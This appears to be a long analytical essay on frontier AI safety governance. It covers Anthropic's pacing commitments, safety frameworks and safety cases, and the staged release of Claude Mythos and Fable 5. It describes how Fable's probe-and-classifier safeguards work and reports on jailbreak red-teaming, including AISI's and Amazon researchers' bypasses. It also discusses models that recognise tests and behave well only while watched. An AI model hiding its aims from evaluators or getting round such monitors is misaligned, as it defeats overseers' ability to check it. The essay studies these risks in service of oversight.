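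Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't believe that, and he thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. So he and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about how hard it is to build AI safely, and counting the companies that have copied Anthropic can't settle that.

Olle Häggström, who wants democratic consent for AI risks, objects to how little Anthropic will do alone. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends developers start with. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models remain before nobody can stop the models. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days for the waits Amodei recommends.

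Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic would answer that a long wait by one company mostly changes who gets there first. This is a fair reply if the rivals are equally close and much less careful. It is weaker against a wait of, say, 30 days, which would be twice as long as Anthropic's own and might still leave it near the front.

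### Should the company in front help write the rules?

The next claim is easier to defend when it comes to influence over research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares studying the risks of powerful AI on 2023 models, which had little ability to deceive or hack, with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models, which can do both, an almost endless gold mine of insight. Safety researchers therefore need access to strong models.

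Researchers don't need the public to have access to the models they study, and if they still have so much to learn from current models, they don't urgently need stronger ones. Amodei similarly argues that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. A company that cites research as its reason for leading should be willing to let outside researchers study its models, even if the results may embarrass it.

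Influence over policy is harder to judge, because a company that advises on rules must also follow them. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company winning the AI race should not also police it. He believes Amodei is sincere, but says Amodei's worries clearly come second to his commercial ambitions, since those worries didn't stop him from preparing to take Anthropic public.

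Karpf complains that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. If governments required the tests that Anthropic already does, its rivals would have to catch up while Anthropic carried on as before. Anthropic can also revise its voluntary proposals whenever they get in its way. Karpf thinks that kind of pressure distorts good intentions in predictable ways, so letting the industry design its own regulation is a mistake even if its leaders mean well.

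Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluator. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors are backed by a government that can impose large fines. Karpf asks who would pay AI evaluators. He argues that they wouldn't be independent if they earned industry salaries from people with money in Anthropic, and that if they earned a fifth as much as the engineers beside them, they would eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. He thinks the result would look less like banking supervision than like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to audit Enron before the energy company collapsed.

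Karpf is persuasive about incentives, but he goes too far in saying that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. The September essay already called on governments to require embedded evaluators elsewhere. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Some of these rules would slow Anthropic too.

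Anthropic's lobbying has been less impressive. In October someone leaked a draft federal bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, wrote that the bill would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because some ideas were too new. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company would accept a bad compromise.

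A leading company can get an idea discussed, but it may not be able to get it adopted. Anthropic conceded in February that its thresholds had done little to create agreement about AI risks, and that governments had been slow to act. In September, Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, but President Trump rejected it within days. Releasing a model a month before a rival would not obviously have changed any of this.

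### Does a democratic lead require an early release?

Amodei also says that the world "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The fear is reasonable, because a government that already spies on its citizens could use powerful AI to spy on them far more thoroughly, or to gain a military advantage over its neighbours. He has argued that if every company in the democratic world stopped building AI, authoritarian countries would carry on.

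But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, so if Anthropic waits two months and OpenAI overtakes it, the United States still leads. The national argument is therefore a much stronger objection to a long halt by all of them than to a delay by one. Amodei himself thinks democratic countries could coordinate a slower pace without losing the American lead.

The argument for responsible leadership also has little bearing on release. An authoritarian government gains nothing from a model that stays on well-protected computers in another country, but foreign companies can start learning from the model once it is public. Release brings in money for more research and helps the country's businesses and defenders, but a government that mainly wants to stay ahead should care more about preventing the theft of weights and controlling chip exports. Mowshowitz similarly says that the United States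 has other ways to slow China down, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

The danger is that people can use an argument about national leadership to defeat any proposal to wait. Trump dismissed even Amodei's modest plan as a gift to China. Anyone who uses the argument should be able to say how large the lead is, how much of it a given delay would use up, and what the country intends to use the rest for.

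*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, raises a deeper objection. It argues that if AI is as dangerous as its makers say, competition between great powers is "suicidally reckless", and only international cooperation can make AI safe. Amodei would answer that the United States should negotiate with China while keeping its lead. He welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A country can negotiate and keep its lead at the same time, as happened in some arms control negotiations, but the lead doesn't make anyone safer if the country uses it only to go faster.

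### How to recognise responsible leadership

A company that leads responsibly should sometimes do things that a company merely trying to look responsible would not, most clearly accepting a delay that weakens its competitive position. In June 2026 the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he didn't think Anthropic's talk of slowing down was genuine. Amodei calls the six-week training delay that followed very substantial in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up half of it.

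He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that outsiders can't always tell when it had no choice. The six-week delay is better evidence than most because Amodei says no incident prompted it.

How a company uses the time also matters. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That was a good use of the time, but it also means the company had been building and running frontier models on systems with those problems.

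Promises count for more when someone else can hold the company to them. Anthropic chose its six-week delay and 14-day wait, and it can shorten the next ones. A stronger sign of responsible leadership would be a contract or law that lets an outsider object, or at least a rule that the company can loosen only after public notice and a wait of some months. It also matters whether a promise has ever stopped the company from doing something it wanted to do.

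A responsible leader also lets people see results that make it look bad. In October, METR agreed with Anthropic to assess its models and safety practices. In November, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had just warned about AI speeding up its own development. But Anthropic can still withdraw METR's access, so its openness will face a harder test if METR finds, shortly before a launch, that a model is unfit for release.

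Finally, a company that says its rivals force it to race should try hard to change that situation. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it is ever right to build a dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than others. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances. For an AI company, that would include publishing safeguards that rivals could use and supporting laws that would slow it down even while it is ahead.

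## How can a developer show that its controls are good enough?

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy that describes how they judge whether their controls are good enough. It covers thresholds, safeguards and the conditions for holding a model back. Some researchers want developers to also write out their whole argument for safety, as nuclear operators do, so that other people can check it for flaws.

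### How a safety framework leads to a decision

The frameworks differ in detail but mostly follow the sequence that the Frontier Model Forum describes. The developer first tests the model for a dangerous ability. For example, to find out whether the model helps people make biological weapons, the developer can compare what novices manage with and without it. The developer then compares the result with a threshold, adds and tests safeguards if the model has crossed it, and judges the risk that remains. Senior staff then decide whether to release the model, limit it to fewer users, or hold it back.

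That first test is easy to get wrong, and a mistake in it undermines everything that follows. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, though it thought the effect was small. It also dropped a fixed safety margin between its models and its thresholds, because the science of testing wasn't yet good enough to justify a precise figure.

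It also gets harder to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that the judgement was "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. This seems a sensible way to treat a borderline result, since the developer has to examine the danger whether or not the model has crossed the threshold.

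Nine of the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares who makes the decisions at the three leading companies. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and OpenAI is revising its own.

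| Framework | What triggers a hold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A firm promise to delay covers only models that can roughly automate AI research, and only in certain competitive situations; otherwise Anthropic weighs risks against benefits | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if a comparison with rivals plays a major role |
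| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | At "High" capability, no release until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk; at "Critical", safeguards must do so during development too | Company leaders, after the internal Safety Advisory Group has evaluated the model; a board committee also receives its reports |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | An alert that a model may be reaching a "Critical Capability Level", where it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards | Internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, which review and approve the response plan |

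OpenAI has the clearest written trigger. For biology, a model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline stays fixed however capable other companies' models become. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI also slowed its training in August 2026, partly because of early evidence that Astra might reach its Critical level in cybersecurity.

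Anthropic promises less about when it will stop but more about explaining itself. It has to publish a risk report every three to six months. Not every release comes with a report, but a significantly more capable model gets its own analysis. An outside review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public report that readers can't judge the risk.

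Anthropic's earlier policies listed particular controls for each level of danger, an approach it came to regard as too rigid. It now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. For known biological weapons, the argument should show that neither access to the model nor theft of its weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A list is easy to check, because a reviewer can confirm that each control, such as a classifier, is running. An argument can cover circumstances that nobody foresaw when the list was written, but somebody has to judge whether it is sound.

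### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged AI companies to produce and share safety cases, and governments to consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

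A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. For example, a developer might claim that a classifier stops novices from getting help with a weapon. The evidence might be that the classifier blocked 990 of 1,000 harmful requests in a test. The developer would then argue that this evidence supports the claim because the 1,000 requests resemble what real novices would ask.

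People often leave out the argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues found that a proposed case for cybersecurity attached evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of new cyberattacks. A reader of such a case can check that a test took place but can't tell whether it was the right test for that claim.

### A short safety case for misuse

In 2025, Joshua Clymer and colleagues published an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. In it, a hypothetical developer has red-teamers attack its safeguards, measures how much effort an attack takes, and estimates how many would-be attackers that effort would deter. The shorter case below follows the same pattern.

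Its main claim is that general release of a hosted model adds little to the chance that someone with basic scientific training will carry out a deadly biological attack. Five smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows how much the model could help | Capability tests; trials with novices | Testers miss an ability, or users connect the model to tools that make it more capable |
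| Safeguards stop most attempts | The share of harmful requests that refusals and classifiers block | Real attackers word their requests differently or split them up |
| Getting past the safeguards costs most attackers more than it is worth | Red-teaming and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find flaws) that record the time and skill needed | Someone publishes a jailbreak that anyone can copy |
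| Monitoring catches most of the rest | Staged attacks from test accounts | An attacker uses many accounts, or finishes before anyone notices |
| A response plan restores protection in time | Timed drills, from discovering a jailbreak to fixing it | The attacker keeps the jailbreak secret, or needs only one answer |

An example with invented numbers shows how the claims fit together. Suppose 200 people a year would seriously try to use the model for an attack, and each would have a 2% chance of succeeding with the model's help and almost none without it. With no safeguards, the model would cause about four successful attacks a year.

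Refusals and classifiers stop 90% of these people, which leaves 20. Three-quarters of the 20 give up when they find out how much work a jailbreak takes, which leaves five. Monitoring catches four of the five. The last person has a 2% chance of success, so the expected number of attacks is 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. The safeguards make the release 200 times safer, but one attack in 50 years would still be far above the limits nuclear regulators set for disasters.

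The multiplication works only if the safeguards don't all fail together. Suppose somebody posts a universal jailbreak online that anyone can easily copy to get past both refusals and classifiers. If all 200 people would use it, only monitoring is left to stop them, and the expected rate rises to 200 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.8 attacks a year. If the developer fixes the flaw within a week, that week adds about 0.015 expected attacks, nearly as many as a normal year. If the repair takes three months, it adds 0.2, as many as ten normal years. The true figures could be worse, because an easy jailbreak might attract people who otherwise wouldn't have tried.

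How quickly the developer has to respond also depends on the harm. Repairing a classifier can cut off someone who needs months of help with laboratory work, but it comes too late to stop someone who needed only a single piece of code for a cyberattack and already has it. A response plan that is adequate for biology may therefore be nearly useless for computer security.

Even if every red-team attempt fails, an attacker who makes many more attempts might succeed. If red-teamers make 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, since at that rate all 1,000 would fail about 5% of the time. With a 0.3% success rate, an attacker who automated 100,000 attempts would succeed about 300 times. The developer therefore also needs evidence that its monitoring would detect someone making that many attempts.

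In October 2024, Anthropic described plans with a similar structure. They had four layers of protection: controls on who gets access, classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring, and procedures for detecting and fixing jailbreaks. For monitoring, a cheap model could scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.

To get better evidence of how hard its safeguards are to beat, Anthropic also set a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounties combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. A company that can find that many flaws itself has a good chance of fixing them before criminals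 find them. But the comparison covers only one type of harm, and, as Anthropic recognised when it set the goal, a system that outperforms bounty hunters may not outperform a hostile government with a large team.

The example case also leaves out people who steal the weights and approved users for whom the developer has relaxed the classifiers. Each would need a separate argument, as would every other type of misuse, and developers may not have thought of them all. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. They add that a frontier model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and what tools they connect to it, so a developer that tests the model in isolation may miss what it can do in a customer's product.

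### Why a misalignment case is harder

Red-teamers can imitate people who try to misuse a model fairly well, but in a misalignment case the opponent may be the model itself, and much of the evidence about its aims comes from its behavior in tests.

Developers can argue that a model isn't capable of serious sabotage, that their controls would stop it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. Anthropic expects early arguments about misalignment risk to rely heavily on the model's limitations. That argument gets weaker with each generation of models, and developers then have to rely more on their controls and on evidence about whether the model would attempt sabotage.

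A capable model may recognise that it is being tested. If it has aims of its own, it then has a reason to behave well until the test is over, so passing is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Suppose a developer starts with a 5% suspicion that a model has dangerous hidden aims, and the model passes every test. If a model with such aims would fail at least one test 95% of the time, the suspicion should fall to about 0.3%. But if it would recognise the tests and pass them all 90% of the time, the suspicion should fall only to about 4.5%.

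Good behaviour in tests may also fail to carry over to real use even if the model isn't hiding anything. A model that behaves well on short tasks may behave differently after days of work, or when it has access to a company's real systems. OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved in ways that its existing tests had not captured, and deception wasn't needed to explain this.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a real safety argument about misalignment, mainly covering Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. Two of its eight main claims are that severe, unnoticed misalignment running through everything a model does is "very unlikely", and that if it did exist, the safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely.

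Anthropic supports that claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an examination of how it trained these particular models, and an assessment of how they behave. Together these are more convincing than any of them alone, but their chances of failure can't simply be multiplied like those of the barriers in the misuse case, because some could fail for the same reason. If models have been recognising tests for several generations, both the good record of the earlier models and the good results of the new ones are less reassuring. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its case that awareness of tests may be more common than it believes.

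The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. This may well catch mistakes, but it can't count as independent. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence.

The best remedy is to gather evidence that doesn't depend on the model's honesty. A developer can limit what the model can reach, require people to review its code, and test its monitoring with planted sabotage. This makes the misalignment case more like a misuse case, with the model as the attacker. These measures give the developer some protection if the model has bad goals, though they won't reveal what its goals are.

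### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to document safety before continuing to train a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because, it said, each new level of capability brings complexity that makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. The documents OpenAI wants to require may therefore fall well short of a full safety case.

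*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, summarises OpenAI's guidelines for training AI safely. Under these guidelines, developers should document how they train a model to behave well, isolate it and monitor it. Developers should also keep records that nobody can alter, and track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour. If nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert within a set time, training should pause automatically.

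The people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, so the guidelines also require someone else on the team to look for flaws in the case and estimate the risk separately in a dissent report. The training team has to respond to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

Individual vetoes make the outcome depend on the most worried reviewer instead of the most optimistic one. If three reviewers each had an independent 60% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, all three would miss it only about 6% of the time. But these reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company, so they are more likely than that to all miss it. OpenAI also wants internal oversight bodies to see the case and auditors to have enough access to check it, which would help if the auditors examined the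 evidence themselves.

The guidelines apply to training, but a developer could use a dissent report and vetoes just as easily before a release. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the published frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each company on 65 weighted criteria based on established practices, and gives quotations and reasons for every score.

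Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best score among the twelve on each criterion would get 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
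| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

No company scored as much as 25% for stating how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero for committing to look for unknown dangers. For important actions such as pausing development, most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", so an outsider can rarely show that a company has broken a commitment. A safety case can't easily make up for this, because without a stated limit on risk, even an excellent estimate of the residual risk isn't enough to decide whether to release the model.

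The scores measure what companies have written down, not how well they carry it out, so a company with careful staff but a vague policy would score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic's 34% predates the 2026 rewrite of its policy, which added risk reports but removed the general promise to pause, so the new version might score higher on some criteria and lower on others.

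Even the best scores on risk analysis are low, which is understandable because the field is young and the methods barely exist. But the median company could triple its overall score by copying commitments that other AI companies have already made, so the field's youth is a poor excuse for that company's low score.

### Are AI safety cases real safety cases?

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but little of the method behind it. Their main complaint is that much of the work on AI concentrates on the decision to release a finished model, whereas engineers in other industries begin the safety case when they start designing a system and update it until they retire the system. In their view, AI researchers also often call a model safe because testers haven't found anything wrong with it. They point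 out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it didn't fail in tests.

They also disagree with a suggestion that evidence about an organisation's culture matters mainly for less capable systems. If nobody fully understands a powerful model, it matters even more that the people building it work carefully and report problems.

AI developers have to depend more on testing than engineers do, because they don't design a model's behaviour part by part, as engineers design an engine. This also makes the tests less reassuring, since the developer has no detailed understanding of the system to compare the results with. But developers make many decisions before a model is finished, such as what data to train it on and which behaviour to reward, and a safety case can examine those. Anthropic's August report does this to some extent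 by considering how it trained its models. OpenAI's guidelines go further by requiring the argument before training continues, when it is still easy to change course.

Other critics doubt that safety cases are useful at all. Feakins and colleagues discuss Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that has to argue that a model is safe will tend to notice the evidence that it is. The York researchers answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk from the beginning, and that Greenblatt's complaint applies to what engineers call "paper safety", a document that serves only to approve a decision already made. Both may be right, because the same template can be used for either kind of document. A good test is whether writing the case has ever caused the developer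 to change the model, its safeguards or the release date.

Ziosi and colleagues make the broader criticism that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models and assume a system with a narrow purpose. They add that some newer safety practices at AI companies may undermine established risk management. The paper deliberately offers no solutions, but it separates problems that nobody yet knows how to solve from those where experts agree and companies haven't acted.

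No company can yet prove that a capable model isn't behaving well only because it recognises a test, so it is fair to ask only that developers admit this and allow for it. But seven of the twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored zero on involving internal auditors, and they have less excuse for that because hiring auditors doesn't require a scientific breakthrough.

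## What did the staged release of Claude Mythos and Fable 5 show?

In 2026 Anthropic gave its strongest hacking model to a few organisations, then released a version with safeguards to everyone, then had to switch both off, all in less than ten weeks. The underlying models had similar abilities throughout.

| Date | What happened | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing | The model's abilities had jumped, and safeguards against misuse weren't ready |
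| 9 June | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its partners | New safeguards were now strong enough for general release |
| 12 June | The US government restricted both models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone | It had to obey the order and couldn't check users' nationality |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned | The government had lifted its controls, and a new classifier blocked the reported bypass |

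### Nine weeks of limited release

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose hacking skill came from its ability to understand and change complex software. By Anthropic's count, it had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

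Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Its launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. By June the project was adding roughly 150 more organisations, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5*.

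In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic said it had decided against general release because of the large increase in capabilities. But it wanted the public to have models of this class eventually. It planned to try new safeguards first on an upcoming Opus model, from its less dangerous main line, according to a passage quoted by the developer Simon Willison (Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*). Willison thought the security risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

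Anthropic's condition for widening access was that its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. It did not promise to wait until partners had repaired the flaws they found. That is a gap, because nine weeks is a short time for a hospital or a water company to install fixes.

Anthropic seems to have used the time well to improve its safeguards. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models describes an automated attacker that tries to get a model to complete short hacking tasks, starting again whenever a safeguard blocks it. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7, 57% on Opus 4.8 and 5% on Fable 5. Anthropic designed this test, and many of the tasks were simple, but a fall that large is hard to dismiss. If Anthropic had released Mythos to the public with safeguards no better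 than those on Opus 4.7, the safeguards would probably have failed often.

### How Fable 5's safeguards work

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but only Fable 5 has the full cybersecurity safeguards. These safeguards restrict abilities like the one Mythos 5 showed in a test on an old version of the Firefox browser. With safeguards off, it produced a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw, in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

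When someone sends Fable a request about hacking, the system works roughly like this:

1. A probe reads the model's internal activity. It screens all traffic.
2. If the probe finds something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a separate language model.
3. That model decides, taking the probe's verdict into account, whether to block the conversation.
4. If it blocks, Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

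Other classifiers did the same for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. Anthropic also wanted to stop rivals from using Fable to build frontier models, but its first plan was a mistake. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong post, it had planned to weaken Fable's help in a narrow set of cases without telling the user. After an angry reaction, it switched to a visible fallback within 48 hours.

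On a set of exploit-writing tasks, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. A user might get some useful work out of Fable before the switch to Opus, which matters more if the dangerous steps come early.

Anthropic also sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable than for earlier models. With a larger margin, the classifiers miss fewer harmful requests. They can also still block a harmful request when a weak jailbreak makes it look somewhat less harmful.

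Suppose every request has a true danger score from 0 to 100, and real harm starts at 60. Without a safety margin, the classifier blocks requests that appear to score 60 or more, so a trick that makes requests look 20 points safer gets requests of up to 79 through. If the classifier blocks from 30 upwards, the same trick only gets requests of up to 49 through, which is below the level of real harm. A trick worth 40 points would still let through harmful requests scoring from 60 to 69.

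This is why Anthropic doesn't treat every successful jailbreak as a failure. In July Anthropic published four categories of request:

| Category | Example | What Fable's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits; finding flaws that other available models can't easily find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Block a large fraction, as part of the safety margin |
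| Benign | Debugging; fixing a known flaw | Allow, though some errors will occur |

### What the safeguards cost users

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes sessions the classifiers interrupted correctly, so the share they interrupted wrongly was smaller.

But the average doesn't reflect how much fallbacks varied between users. Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, so a biologist would have seen fallbacks constantly, while a person who uses Fable to write letters may never see one. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, admitted in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the safeguards would block some benign requests at first, and said the company wanted to make the model generally available, safely, as soon as it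 could.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Anthropic instead released it with a crude classifier, then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. By August, Anthropic had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly on everyday matters such as understanding symptoms or laboratory results.

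This seems a good trade-off, since a wrongly blocked question is much easier to correct than a biological attack. Programmers and lawyers also didn't have to wait for a problem in biology to be solved. But blocking biology questions weakens the argument that early release brings medical treatments sooner. In August, Anthropic conceded that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Those benefits depended on separate access for approved researchers, which didn't require a general release.

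### What 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak supports

When Anthropic announced Fable, it reported that outside hackers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. Most of that testing was on a different model. According to the system card, the public contest used Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. In about 100,000 attempts, participants found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but no universal one. A smaller private contest on Fable received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

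Taken at face value, finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 hours rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 per 1,000 hours. The calculation is the same as for 1,000 failed attempts. At a steady rate of 3 per 1,000 hours, testers would still have about a 5% chance (e^(−3)) of finding none.

Three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours is one every 333 hours, or about one for every week of full-time work by eight people. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the contest can't rule out a rate that high, and a popular model attracts many attackers. If 500 people each spent 20 hours trying to break it, they could find as many as 30 universal jailbreaks in those 10,000 hours.

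Anthropic later said that its testers had spent thousands of hours in total. If that means 3,000 comparable hours without a success, the limit falls to 1 success per 1,000 hours.

All of this assumes that later attackers resemble the testers, and Anthropic acknowledges several ways they may not. Contestants had no direct programming access to the model, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't rewind a conversation after a block and try again. A criminal with a good script could make 100,000 attempts in much less than 1,000 hours, so hours of testing are a poor measure of how well the safeguards would hold against that kind of attacker. But a criminal also has to worry about monitoring and may lose the account.

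AISI's results show that skill matters even more than time. Anthropic gave AISI the final version of Fable's cyber safeguards, and AISI attacked them with manual and automated methods. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to longer tasks, in which the model sometimes carried out several harmful steps in a row. They could not yet reliably get the model to complete a whole long task, and were still working on that when Anthropic released it.

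AISI warned that these were interim results from a compressed test, and that the time it took did not measure how Fable compares with other models. But the results are consistent with AISI's wider experience. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, says that every system AISI had tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass.

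Other testers had mixed results. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, got Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards to exploit a Firefox vulnerability, but needed five days just to adapt its method to the launch version. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task and failed. An unnamed partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single questions, and Fable never complied. But AISI got answers to single questions within hours, so resistance to published jailbreaks seems to be weak evidence of resistance to a capable team with new ones.

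Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak was therefore accurate, but the best outside team had made partial progress toward one. SecurityWeek's launch report, which said that independent testers had failed to uncover critical bypasses, was too optimistic.

There is a good case that Anthropic should have waited for AISI to finish, because AISI was in the middle of an attack that would soon either work or fail. Anthropic would answer that it never expected perfect safeguards. It expected the classifiers to hold for several days against top experts, and it relied on monitoring to catch anyone who got through. That standard is coherent, but it depends heavily on the monitoring, which a bug bounty doesn't test.

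AISI had less chance to provide this kind of evidence later. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1.

### The government's order

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The firm called this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all users. Its other models stayed available.

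The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

The government's reasons are known mostly from press reports. According to CyberScoop, officials concluded that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. The teiss headline *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* describes a more specific fear. A senior official also complained that Anthropic's response to the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

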